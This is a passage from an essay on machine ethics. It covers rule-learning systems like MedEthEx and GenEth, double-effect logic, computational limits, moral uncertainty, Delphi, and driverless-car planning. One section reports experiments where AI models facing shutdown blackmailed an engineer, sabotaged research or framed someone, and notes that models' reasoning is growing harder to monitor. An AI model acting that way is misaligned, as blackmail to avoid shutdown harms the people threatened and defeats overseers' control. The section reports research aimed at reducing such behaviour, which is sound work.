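A positive number counts in favour of the better action. No fixed weights for harm (h), benefit (b) and autonomy (a) fit these four verdicts. The chemotherapy case requires 2h + 2b > 2a, so h + b > a. The antibiotic case requires 3a > 4(h + b). Together they imply 3a > 4a, which is impossible if autonomy has a positive weight.

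MedEthEx therefore uses inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that looks for logical rules that cover every positive example and no negative one. Swapping the two actions in each case provides the negative examples. The program learned that one action is better than another if at least one of these clauses is true of the differences between them:

- autonomy is at least 3;
- harm is at least −1, benefit at least −3 and autonomy at least −1;
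- harm is at least 1 and autonomy at least −2;
- benefit is at least 3 and autonomy at least −2.

Under this principle, the health worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would lead to any avoidable harm or a severe loss of benefit. Training on only four cases produced the principle, which covers all 18 cases that can arise in this dilemma. Doctors can read the rule and dispute it.

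However, the rule does not transfer well to other fields. Suppose an engineer applied it to the two-against-one case, scoring two deaths as −2 for harm and one death as −1, with no difference in benefit or autonomy. Swerving would then be better than staying, because its harm score is higher by 1. But staying would also be better than swerving, because a harm difference of −1 satisfies the clause with three conditions when benefit and autonomy are equal. This contradiction never arises with the patients, since accepting and trying again always differ by two or three points on autonomy. MedEthEx was not designed for cars, but the example shows why a principle learned in one field needs new cases before anyone uses it in another.

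Anderson and Anderson (2014) present GenEth, a tool that builds a separate principle for each field through a dialogue with ethicists. GenEth starts with a rule so general that it ranks every action above every other. It then raises the minimum scores in the rule until the rule gives no wrong verdicts, and adds another clause whenever this excludes a right one. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, the ethicists have to identify a feature they left out or use a finer scale.

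The Andersons' driving example concerns a car that may take control from its human driver. Its duties are to prevent collisions, stay in lane, respect the driver's autonomy, keep to the speed limit and prevent imminent harm to people. The car should leave the driver alone in two of the first four cases, when the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object and when the driver is speeding to a hospital. It should take over in the other two, when the driver weaves in and out of the lane for no visible reason and when the driver brakes for a bale of hay with another vehicle close behind.

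From these verdicts GenEth infers that one action is better than another if it scores at least one point higher on lane-keeping or on preventing collisions. It is also better if its scores minus the other action's are at least −1 on lane-keeping, −1 on autonomy and −3 on imminent harm.

Suppose a driver is about to hit a person and has not begun to brake. The Andersons give taking control an advantage of 2 on imminent harm and a disadvantage of 2 on autonomy, with no other differences. None of the rule's clauses favours taking control, and the last one favours leaving the driver alone, so a car that followed the rule at this stage would let the driver hit the person. The Andersons include this case later in their list, with the obvious verdict that the car should take over, and adding it would make GenEth revise the rule. But the argument for moral machines relied on their coping with situations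 that nobody had listed, and this rule fails in a very ordinary situation until an ethicist thinks of it and enters it.

In an "Ethical Turing Test" of the finished principles, ethicists agreed with the system's judgment on 123 of 140 questions, about 88%. Each clause of a principle can also be traced to the cases that produced it, so the system can cite those cases to justify what it did.

In the two-against-one case, GenEth's output depends on the ethicists' judgments. If they agree on swerving, it will learn that one fewer death outweighs staying in lane. If they disagree, the Andersons' rule against acting without a consensus does not help, because a car without brakes cannot decline to act. The scoring is also open to dispute, since an ethicist might record staying on course either as harming two people or as failing to help them. Ross thought that avoiding harm generally matters more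 than doing good, so recording it as a failure to help could make staying the better action.

### Double effect in logic

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, take up the doctrine that Pereira and Saptawijaya had programmed earlier. They express it in a richer logic that can represent what an agent knows, believes and intends. An act complies with their version of the doctrine if it meets five conditions:

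1. The act is not forbidden in itself.
2. Its net benefit is greater than a set threshold.
3. The agent intends the good effects and none of the bad ones.
4. The bad effects are not a means to the good ones.
5. The agent would prefer not to be in a situation that requires the act.

They formalised only the first four. The fifth concerns what the agent would prefer if things were different, and that kind of reasoning is hard to automate.

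One of their test scenarios has the same structure as the two-against-one case. A trolley is heading for two people, and a switch would divert it onto a track where it would kill one. No rule in the program forbids using the switch. Each death counts as −1, so replacing two deaths with one gives a net benefit of 1, which is above the threshold of 0.5. To establish the intention, the researchers give the program an obligation to save the two people. From this it derives an intention to save them, but no intention to kill the third person.

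To test whether the third person's death is a means of saving the two, the program deletes every statement that mentions the third person and checks whether the two would still survive. In the switch scenario they would, because the trolley still changes track, so the death is a side effect and throwing the switch is permissible. In another scenario, the only way to stop the trolley is to push the third person in front of it. With that person deleted, nothing stops the trolley and the two die, so the death is a means and pushing is impermissible. Most people reach the same verdicts as the program.

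A car that used this program could swerve in the two-against-one case, but the doctrine only permits swerving. The researchers added the duty to save the two. In the one-against-one case, swerving has a net benefit of zero, so the doctrine rules it out and the car stays on course. That result depends on treating the present course as a default that needs no justification, which is natural for a bystander at a switch but less so for a car that will kill someone whichever way it goes.

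Computing time is a practical concern. In the switch scenario, the two simulations and the test for means took about 2.2 seconds in total, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 30 metres. Faster computers would help, and engineers could run the check in advance for crashes they can foresee.

A more serious difficulty is that the program needs information about the car's intentions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that each hit a dog to avoid hitting a person. One of them has learned to like killing dogs and intends to kill them when it can. The two cars behave identically, but only the car without this intention complies with the doctrine. An inspector who can see only a system's inputs and outputs therefore cannot verify that it complies, and asking the system to report its intentions means trusting its report. In a car that runs on a neural network, engineers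 may find nothing that clearly corresponds to an intention.

The 2017 program also could not handle uncertainty, a large gap for driving. *Strength Factors* (2017) adds an uncertainty system for this kind of logic. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019), in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, sketch an algorithm to help automate its proofs. Neither addition solves the problem of reading intentions.

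### What a computer cannot work out

In all these examples, a person had already listed the options and described their effects. A machine working alone would have to do both, and either task could continue indefinitely.

Programmers can limit the endless consequences that worried Wallach and Allen. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord count effects only up to a time limit that the programmer sets. Programmers can also discount later effects. If each year's effects count for 0.9 times as much as the previous year's, an effect 50 years away counts for about 0.5 per cent of its full value. Either method makes the calculation finite, but choosing the limit or discount is itself a moral decision about how much the future matters.

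A related difficulty is the frame problem, which the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes identified in 1969. A logical description of an action has to specify both what the action changes and everything that stays the same. Diverting a trolley moves the trolley but leaves the other track, the people's positions and the weather as they were. There are too many such facts to list. The trolley program includes axioms stating what an action leaves unchanged, which work because its world contains only two tracks, a trolley and a few people.

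Philosophers also use the name "frame problem" for the broader problem of how a machine can tell which of countless facts are relevant without examining them all. In a crash, the relevant fact might be a wet road, a child behind a parked van or an open manhole. No general rule for relevance exists, and some philosophers take this as one reason to doubt that morality can be codified.

In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) examines how quickly the computation needed to solve a moral problem grows with the problem's size. Computer scientists call a problem of size n tractable if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n². Stenseke first assumes that the machine can find the value of any outcome instantly. Choosing the best of n actions is then easy, because the machine only has to check each one. If it can combine actions into plans, the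 number of possibilities grows much faster, especially if the order of the actions matters.

| Available actions | Single actions to check | Combinations | Ordered sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |

If any combination of actions could be the best, the machine cannot safely skip one. With 30 actions, there are more than a billion combinations, even if order does not matter.

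Real machines also have to predict outcomes. A common tool is the Bayesian network, a diagram of how the probability of each event depends on others. Stenseke's example links a runaway trolley to the number of operators on duty, their stress, the weather and whether it is a public holiday. Calculating exact probabilities in such networks is NP-hard in general, and so is approximating them. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every yes-or-no problem for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. If the machine can observe only part of its surroundings, finding the best plan over a fixed period is PSPACE-complete, which is probably harder still. Finding the best plan over an unlimited period is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every case.

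Stenseke cites a 2020 study by Lindner and colleagues, in which the time needed to check a plan against simple deontological principles grew only in proportion to the plan's length, while the utilitarian check was PSPACE-complete. But Stenseke warns against concluding that rule-based ethics is computationally simple. A machine can quickly apply a rule against harming people only after it has recognised the people and worked out what would harm them. The golden rule, on one reading, requires an agent to check each action against everyone else's preferences. With two actions, five preferences per person and eight billion people, that takes 80 billion checks, which a computer could do, but nobody could supply it with all those preferences.

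Stenseke's conclusion that perfect moral machines are impossible is right if "perfect" means always finding the best action, but people can't do that either. The results also concern the worst case, and many practical problems are easier. Stenseke notes that Bentham and other classical utilitarians proposed their principle as a standard for judging acts rather than a procedure to follow before every act. The two-against-one case has two options and known outcomes, so it takes almost no computation. The limits matter much more for a machine that has to plan a whole journey or a day of nursing care.

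None of these results depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the claim that solving 3-SAT, a standard logic problem in NP, takes exponential time. The numbers of plans come from simple arithmetic, and the undecidability result is proved without any such assumption. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, but to conclude that it has no efficient solution, we must assume that P, the class of problems that computers can solve in polynomial time, is different from NP. That question was still open in early December 2026. For PSPACE-complete problems, it is enough to assume that P differs from PSPACE. Stenseke's looser remark that the running time of intractable problems grows exponentially is stronger than these assumptions justify, because some running times, such as n raised to the power log n, grow faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential.

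### Acting when the theory is in doubt

Even with unlimited computing power, engineers would not know which moral theory to program. They could pick the one they find most plausible, but then a theory they think has a 49% chance of being true could have no influence. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend an alternative for cases where different theories' ratings of the options can be compared. It treats moral uncertainty much like uncertainty about facts. The engineers score each option's choiceworthiness, which is how good it is according to a particular theory. They multiply each score by their credence in that theory, meaning how probable they think it is, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total.

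Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in a theory on which only the number of deaths matters, and 0.4 in one on which active killing is forbidden and letting the car continue is much less serious.

| Option | Fewest deaths (0.6) | Ban on active killing (0.4) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on course | −2 | −1 | 0.6 × (−2) + 0.4 × (−1) = −1.6 |
| Swerve | −1 | −3 | 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × (−3) = −1.8 |

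Staying scores higher, although the engineers think the theory that favours swerving is more likely to be true. The ban has more influence because the difference between its scores is twice as large as the difference between the other theory's scores. If p is the credence in the fewest-deaths theory, staying scores −1 − p and swerving scores −3 + 2p. The two are equal when p is two thirds, and above that the car should swerve.

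But the two theories' scores may not be comparable. Under the fewest-deaths theory, −1 means one death. The ban doesn't specify how many deaths an act of killing is equivalent to, so its scores of −3 for swerving and −1 for staying mean little more than that swerving is worse. The engineers could halve them to −1.5 and −0.5 and still represent what the ban's supporters believe. Staying would then score −1.4 overall and swerving −1.2, so the car would swerve. If the ban were absolute and killing scored minus infinity, the car would stay on course even if the engineers gave the ban only a one-in-a-million chance of being right.

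One remedy is to rescale the theories so that their scores have the same spread. With only two options, the gap between the options' scores is then the same in both theories, so the more probable theory always determines the choice. This solves the technical problem, but the procedure no longer takes account of how much is at stake, which was the original aim. Some theories also only rank the options, without measuring how much better one is than another, so they have no scores to rescale.

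Proportional-chances voting avoids these comparisons. The machine picks a theory at random, with probability equal to its credence in that theory, and takes the option the theory ranks highest. In the example, the car would swerve with probability 0.6 and stay with probability 0.4, however the scores were scaled. This draw between theories has a different purpose from a lottery that gives each potential victim a fair chance of survival.

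The drawback is that the car will sometimes do what its makers think is probably wrong. In crashes like this one, it would kill an average of 1.4 people, compared with 1 if it always swerved and 2 if it always stayed. It would also sometimes follow an unpleasant theory. If the engineers gave a 1% credence to the view that property matters more than pedestrians, the car would act on that view in one crash in a hundred.

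Toby Newberry and Ord reduce some of these drawbacks in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021). They imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence, and the delegates can bargain before a proportional-chances vote. The fewest-deaths delegates, for example, do not care what happens in the one-against-one case. They could promise to vote for staying on course there if the ban's delegates vote for swerving in the two-against-one case. Whether the ban's delegates should accept depends on how often each kind of crash occurs and how strongly they object to each swerve. In Nick Bostrom's earlier version, the delegates bargain as if the vote were a lottery, but the option with the most votes always wins, so the car's behaviour would not involve chance.

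## Whether moral judgment can be coded or learned

Each program described so far needed somebody to state a principle, a list of duties or a set of scores before it could run. Some philosophers reject codifiability, the claim that correct moral judgment can be stated in full as rules that anyone could apply without further judgment. If they are right, the top-down approach has a limit that faster computers will not remove. A machine might still learn moral judgment from examples.

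### The anti-codifiability argument

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, directed the argument at autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Most objections to such weapons concern faults that engineers might one day fix, such as poor target recognition. The three philosophers wanted an objection that would hold however good the technology became:

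1. A machine can exercise moral judgment only if moral judgment is codifiable, because machines can only follow rules.
2. Moral judgment is not codifiable.
3. Therefore no machine can exercise moral judgment.

The claim about morality draws on John McDowell and Jonathan Dancy. In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), McDowell argued that however carefully we draw up a moral code, applying it mechanically will strike us as wrong in some cases. Dancy's particularism offers an explanation. The truth of a remark usually counts in favour of making it, but counts against making it if the remark tells a murderer where his victim is hiding.

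Purves and colleagues add that many people who believe in moral principles also think that applying them takes judgment. John Stuart Mill accepted that rules of conduct always need exceptions. Brad Hooker judges acts by the rules that would have the best results if people generally accepted them, but he says it can take sensitivity and imagination to tell whether a rule applies.

Their claim about machines relies on Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of artificial intelligence, who denied that formal rules could reproduce the tacit knowledge behind human skill. They don't commit to one account of moral judgment, which might require conscious experience, practical wisdom, or the ability to adjust principles and intuitions until they fit together. They think a programmed computer lacks all three.

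Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that machines would do more harm than people. Purves and colleagues distinguish moral mistakes from factual ones, such as taking a pedestrian for a shadow, and practical ones, such as braking too late. They expect driverless cars to make fewer factual and practical mistakes than human drivers. They also regard a machine's lack of moral judgment as a strong reason against letting it decide who lives, but one that large enough benefits could outweigh. (Their article's other argument, that machines cannot act for the right reasons, does not depend on codifiability.)

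### Do the rules run out?

Suppose an engineer gives the car in the two-against-one case the rule "steer towards fewer people". A critic imagines that the two pedestrians on the crossing had cut the car's brake lines. The engineer adds an exception for saboteurs, and the critic replies that one of the two was forced to do it at gunpoint. McDowell predicts that this series of counterexamples and exceptions has no end.

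That is a prediction rather than a proof, and a defender of principles can learn from the series. The reasons for the exceptions suggest a better principle, that people who culpably create a danger should bear more of it. This principle may well be true, but nobody can apply it mechanically, because deciding who is culpable takes judgment.

*A Pluralist Hybrid Model For Moral AIs* distinguishes two ways morality could be uncodifiable. It is uncodifiable in principle if, as Dancy believes, moral thought does not depend on general principles. It is uncodifiable in practice if true principles exist but programmers cannot turn them into a working algorithm. Utilitarianism may be an example of the second, because a machine would have to know so much to apply it.

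Bentham meant his principle as a criterion of rightness (what makes an act right) rather than a decision procedure (how an agent chooses). A moral theory can therefore be true but useless to an engineer, and "brake hard and stay in lane" can be a good procedure for a car without being a plausible theory of ethics. Dancy's arguments are stronger against moral theories than against modest procedures for narrow tasks.

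*A Pluralist Hybrid Model For Moral AIs* proposes a system in which a learned component estimates the relevant quantities and stated moral rules determine the decision. In a car, the learned component might estimate a 0.9 chance of killing the pedestrian at the side, and the car would then compare the options using a rule that inspectors can read. One rule the article discusses accepts any option whose expected outcomes are all good enough. If "good enough" means nobody dies, neither option passes in the two-against-one case and the car needs another rule.

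This division of labour works for deaths because a program can estimate the probability of a death without using any moral concepts. It works less well for culpability, because a component that estimated a pedestrian's culpability would already be making the moral judgment that was supposed to come from the stated rules.

The claim that morality cannot be codified also needs a limit, because a program could in theory match a wise person's choices on the same information. In the ten seconds before a crash, a car's digital sensors can produce only a finite number of different readings, so a table could list the response that a wise person would choose for each one. The table would be far too large for anyone to write, but a computer could follow it. The claim must therefore mean that nobody could write the rules down in a usable form, or that following them would not count as judgment. If the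 difficulty is only in writing the rules, a machine might acquire the right responses some other way.

### Dancy and Allen on what to build

Dancy made a similar suggestion to Allen in 2011, in an online forum run by the National Humanities Center in the United States. *The Future of Moral Machines*, the essay under discussion, began by calling machines that can follow moral principles a remote prospect. Dancy thought that following principles was the wrong goal, because it introduced "a piece of optional theory" into the statement of the problem. In his view, we want a machine that responds appropriately to complicated new situations, as a wise person would. The machine need not have principles of appropriateness, or even the concept.

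Dancy's example was negligence. No general criteria settle whether someone was negligent, yet people who understand the concept can tell case by case. An influential restatement of American accident law leaves the matter to juries for this reason. Once a jury has found negligence, someone must still decide whether it was culpable and what the response should be. Dancy thought that no rule settles any of these questions.

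He also made the task easier by requiring only that a machine select the right option, not that it feel the regret a wise person feels when they have to break one duty to keep a weightier one. Even selecting the right option is hard, since a slight difference between two situations can change what we should do.

Dancy suggested building such a machine with connectionist systems, now usually called neural networks. They might learn from past cases under guidance, much as children do, and engineers might then copy what one machine had learned into another. But humans have no set of rules for choosing appropriate responses, and Dancy said that we have no idea how to design a machine that follows such rules on its own and concluded that we should not be trying.

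Allen replied that their views were closer than Dancy supposed. Editors had cut a passage suggesting that ethical theories mainly identify dimensions for evaluating actions after the fact, such as overall well-being or respect for others, and need not supply the agent's reasons for acting at the time. Allen treated principles as rules of thumb that other considerations can override, with no higher principle to settle conflicts between them. He quoted Dancy's view that a feature that mattered in one case might matter in the next, so it is worth checking, but we cannot assume that it must.

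Allen then objected to what he took to be Dancy's conclusion, that we have no idea how to build machines with subtle judgment and should not try. He said he would need a much more detailed case about the risks before giving up on building something more limited than full moral agency.

Dancy answered that this was a misreading. He had meant that nobody knows how to build a machine that follows moral principles in the right sort of way, and had not said the same of machines with subtle judgment. His point was that people who start from the wrong conception of the task will be attempting the impossible.

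Allen accepted the correction but still wanted to find out how far a rule-bound system could get. He compared the problem to Go, which the best programs in 2011 played at an advanced amateur level, well below the top human players. A rule-bound moral machine might be serviceable in the same way. He found the Andersons' method of inferring principles from ethicists' verdicts interesting, though he had doubts about their notion of expertise and thought they described the dilemmas too thinly.

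By the end, Allen and Dancy disagreed only about whether a rule-bound machine is worth attempting. Allen has the better case for narrow tasks, since a car with two options and a count of pedestrians does not need a jury's judgment. AlphaGo later supported Dancy's view of how to reach a higher standard, because it relied on learning from games rather than on experts' rules for good play. However, a program's play in Go can be scored by who won, while its answer to a moral example can be scored only against the verdict somebody has attached to that example.

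### What a learning machine follows

The premise that machines can only follow rules is true in the sense that even a neural network is a program. It multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes them through simple functions, usually in many layers. Programmers choose this layout and a procedure for adjusting the weights when the output is wrong. The procedure then sets the weights, and programmers need not write in any moral rule.

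A small formula shows how such a system could handle the reversals that interest Dancy. Let p be 1 if an act gives somebody pleasure and 0 otherwise, and let c be 1 if that pleasure is in cruelty and 0 otherwise. A fixed weight on p would make pleasure always count in favour of the act, or always against it. The score p × (1 − 2c), however, is +1 for innocent pleasure and −1 for cruel pleasure. A defender of principles could fairly call this formula a principle. But a network with billions of weights can represent a vast number of such interactions, and nobody can write them out as a moral code.

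The anti-codifiability argument is ambiguous about what "codifiable" means. McDowell and Dancy deny that people could write down a moral code and apply it without judgment, but a machine needs only a program that produces the right outputs, whoever or whatever wrote it. If the premise about morality uses "codifiable" in the first sense and the premise about machines uses it in the second, the conclusion does not follow.

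Purves and colleagues could answer that a network's outputs are not judgments, because the network has no consciousness or practical wisdom. That may be right, but it is a different argument. If a lack of consciousness disqualifies the machine, it does so whether or not morality can be codified.

### Delphi

Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and several universities tested the learning approach on a large scale. In October 2021 they put a program called Delphi online, where anyone could type in a situation and get a moral verdict. The fullest account is the journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025).

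The researchers had the machine learn from examples for two reasons. First, stated rules such as "it is wrong to lie" and "it is wrong to hurt your loved ones" conflict in ordinary life, and machines apply abstract rules badly. Second, learning from many people's verdicts reduced the influence of the researchers' own moral views. They traced the method to John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that a philosopher could collect people's judgments about many cases and look for the patterns behind them.

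They built Delphi in three stages:

1. They started from T5-11B, a language model with 11 billion weights. A language model is a neural network that learns patterns in text by predicting missing or following words.
2. They used a version of T5-11B with further training on questions of common sense, such as why a child should not touch an electric socket with a coin.
3. They trained this version on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million moral judgments from paid online workers, most of them educated white Americans.

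Delphi's verdicts can shift with context in the way particularists emphasise. It rates killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong. On examples held back from training, its verdicts matched the workers' labels 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4, a general language model. When trained on only a thousandth of the training examples, it reached 86.9%.

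Much of the gap between the program and general models came from the general models' lack of examples, since GPT-3 scored 60.2% with none and 82.8% when its prompt included some. The score also measures agreement with the workers, who can be wrong. The program gets one label in fourteen wrong, and some of those errors may be ones no sane person would make.

Delphi did that. Jiang and colleagues report that it misjudged "performing genocide if it creates jobs". Allen recalled in the conversation published by the Carnegie Council that it condemned mashing potatoes "violently" to feed one's children. Another Carnegie Council article found that it rated spending $15,000 or $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as okay, and $15 billion as wasteful. Users soon got it to give racist and sexist verdicts, and within days the website had a disclaimer. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human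 Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* mentions a weakness that matters more for cars. Delphi had trouble with illegal acts such as running a red light, which an emergency may excuse but being in a hurry does not.

The researchers also measured bias. They combined 213 descriptions of people with 38 statements of human rights, such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counted any disagreement from Delphi as an error. The error rate was 1.3% across the resulting 8,094 statements, and about 6% for those that described people by wealth or class. When the researchers changed the wording to say that people *should* have the right, the overall error rate fell to 0.2%. They think Delphi had learned the difference between the world as it is and the world people want. That reading is charitable, because the original sentences were also claims about rights, and a reliable system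 should have accepted them in either form.

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *A word on machine ethics*, audited Delphi and rejected the project of automating moral judgments in this way. They wanted machine ethics to focus on current and near-future uses of technology, with transparency, democratic values and clear accountability. The journal version of the Delphi paper partly addresses Allen's complaint that Delphi's designers relied on bottom-up learning alone. It considers a hybrid approach, citing Rawls's later view that principles of justice must also correct people's judgments.

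Jiang and colleagues describe a hybrid system that breaks a situation such as "shooting a bear to save your child" into parts and paraphrases. It collects Delphi's verdict on each and also applies ten stated rules, one of which forbids killing. A solver then looks for the overall verdict that satisfies as many of the logical links between these results as possible. This is a sensible way to catch an error about genocide. It would help less in the two-against-one case, where a rule against killing counts against both options.

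### Language models on moral dilemmas

General language models now do much more than Delphi could, and can explain their verdicts at length. Ahmad and Takemoto gave language models the driverless-car dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a large online survey, and found that they can come close to the average human preference. But a model can predict what people prefer without reasoning well. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, compare predicting moral preferences to predicting how people answer mathematics questions, where a perfect predictor would reproduce common mistakes such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller.

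They also cite a 2022 study by Albrecht and colleagues, who found that language models with "superhuman" scores on ethics tests reversed their verdicts when the researchers reworded a case without changing its moral content. This would be a serious fault in a car, because its verdict could depend on whether the scene was described as "swerve into the man" or "steer towards the man".

To test more than verdicts, Kilov and colleagues gave twelve short moral stories to six models released in 2024 and early 2025. They asked each model to identify the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why they matter, reach a conclusion and say what else it would need to know. They put the same questions to members of the public and picked the best human answer to each story. Then 590 other people compared pairs of answers, with no verdict marked as correct.

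The stories in this first experiment came from published research and made the moral issues obvious. No model did significantly worse than the human answers on any of the five tasks, and four models did modestly better at identifying what mattered. Based on GPT-4o's score on that task, for example, judges would prefer its answer to the human one about 58% of the time.

For the second experiment, the researchers used twelve new stories, removed morally loaded language and mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. Three of the six models now did significantly worse than the public at picking out the relevant facts. The lowest score, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, implies that judges would prefer its answer about 41% of the time. The other three models' answers did not differ significantly from the human ones. Once the relevant facts had been identified, no model was significantly worse at giving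 reasons or drawing a conclusion. Professional philosophers did no better than the public on any task.

The change between the experiments is informative because the researchers selected the best human answers in both. But twelve stories about personal relationships are a small sample, and differences in writing style may have influenced the judges. Much stronger models have also replaced these six, so the scores are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. The more lasting finding is that a test that lists the relevant facts in advance can hide the hardest part of moral judgment, which is identifying those facts. Wallach and Allen's case for machine morality depended on that part of judgment.

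### Training on reasons

If examples of good verdicts aren't enough, developers can also train a model on the reasons for them. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried this at Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude. Earlier researchers had placed models in fictional dilemmas where they could pursue a goal by unethical means. In one, a model about to be shut down could blackmail the engineer responsible, and models from several companies sometimes did so.

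Researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of text and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Further training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also discusses its ethical reasons | about 3% |
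| A larger set of the same kind | about 1% |

A very different set of texts consists of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice but never has to act. Training on this set worked as well as training on the largest set of dilemmas, with about 1/28 as much text. The model also did better on a broader check for misbehaviour, which suggests it had learned more than how to pass one kind of test.

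A further experiment trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave, and on stories about AIs that behave well. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. Stated principles and learned responses are hard to separate here, because the model learns from text about written principles rather than applying them line by line. This approach is closer to Allen's rules of thumb than to the logic programs of Powers or Govindarajulu and Bringsjord.

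It is less certain that the reasons themselves made the difference. In the advice experiment, misbehaviour rose sharply, to 19%, without a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution. But that rewriting could have improved an answer's tone, care and choice of action as well as its reasons. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not fully understand why several of their methods work.

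The experiments also leave open whether a model's stated reasons determine what it does in a particular case. The researchers use "reasoning" to mean the explanation that a user sees, and they switched off the model's separate private reasoning in these training sets. Training on good explanations can improve behaviour even if the explanations a model later gives do not cause its actions. One way to check is to change the fact cited in the explanation. If a model says it would swerve because two people are ahead, but still swerves when only one is ahead, the number of people did not determine its choice.

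Such checks matter more as models rely less on written reasoning. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Lindsey's team at Anthropic therefore puts more effort into examining activity inside the network directly.

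Lindsey also writes that alignment training, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend, "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. These observations came seven months after the results on training with reasons and suggest caution in interpreting them. Kutasov and colleagues had also found that training directly on dilemmas like those in the test lowered the test score without reducing misbehaviour in separate audits. McDowell expected that, for every written code, a case would arise that it did not cover. A learned disposition can also fail in unforeseen cases, and nobody can inspect it beforehand as they could a code.

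### Randomness in a model's answers

A language model can give different answers to the same question, because its output usually involves a random choice. The model builds its answer from tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token. A setting called temperature controls how far the draw favours high scores. If token i has score zᵢ and the temperature is T, then

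probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) ÷ Σ exp(zⱼ / T), where the sum covers all the tokens

Suppose a model must answer the two-against-one case with either "swerve", which scores 2, or "stay", which scores 1.

| Temperature | Swerve | Stay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 38% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 0.7% |

As the temperature approaches zero, the model always answers "swerve". In practice, the randomness often changes the wording more than the substance. Kilov and colleagues kept each model's default temperature, collected five answers to each story and found them similar enough to use only the first. However, they compared the meaning of whole answers, and two long answers can score as very similar while recommending opposite actions.

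Although chance affects the result, this is not a fair lottery. In an equal lottery, somebody decides that each option should have the same probability and can defend that decision to the people at risk. Nobody chose the 73% and 27% above, which come from patterns in the training text and can shift with a change of wording. Suppose that in the one-against-one case the model gives a higher score to hitting whichever pedestrian the prompt mentions second. At a temperature of 1, a score gap of one point would give that person a 73% risk of death and the other a 27% risk, for no reason that either could accept. Raising the temperature brings the two risks closer together, but they become equal only if the scores are equal.

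The random draw can also affect the explanation. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a model that gives its verdict first then generates reasons for whichever verdict came up. The same model might defend swerving in one run and not swerving in the next, without mentioning that chance had made the difference. A model that reasons before it answers has the same problem, because a random choice of words can change the direction of its reasoning. Engineers who want a real lottery can avoid this by setting the probabilities themselves and using a separate random number generator for the draw.

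## How a car's software can distribute unavoidable harm

A driverless car's software produces a new path many times a second, whether or not a crash is near. *Algorithmic Decision-Making in AVs* (Lim and Taeihagh, 2019) divides this work into three stages. Perception turns sensor readings into a picture of the surroundings. Planning sets the route, manoeuvres such as lane changes, and the exact movements needed to carry them out. Control then calculates the steering angle and speed needed to follow the plan.

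A common kind of planner predicts where everyone nearby will be over the next few seconds. It generates many candidate trajectories, which are paths with a speed at every point, gives each a penalty score, and picks the one with the lowest score. It repeats this process a fraction of a second later.

### Moral weights in ordinary driving

Suppose a car comes up behind a cyclist and its planner compares three trajectories, with invented costs:

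| Trajectory | Danger to the cyclist | Delay | Discomfort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass closely | 6 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Cross into the next lane and pass widely | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Wait behind | 1 | 7 | 0 | 8 |

The car passes the cyclist, leaving a wide gap. If an engineer halves the penalty for delay, the total penalty for waiting falls to 4.5, the lowest of the options, and the car waits instead. Whoever set the penalty for delay has decided how much danger a cyclist should bear to save a passenger time, even though nobody has written a rule about crashes.

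A car's position in its lane also moves risk from one person to another. A car that keeps further from a lorry on its left drives closer to the small car on its right, and over millions of miles people in small cars will have slightly more crashes. Two Carnegie Mellon philosophers give another example in *How Driverless Cars Think*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*. A car cannot always both drive as safely as possible and obey the law, because the safest speed may be illegal when everyone else is speeding. The developer has to choose whether safety or the law comes first, and the philosophers think either choice is defensible.

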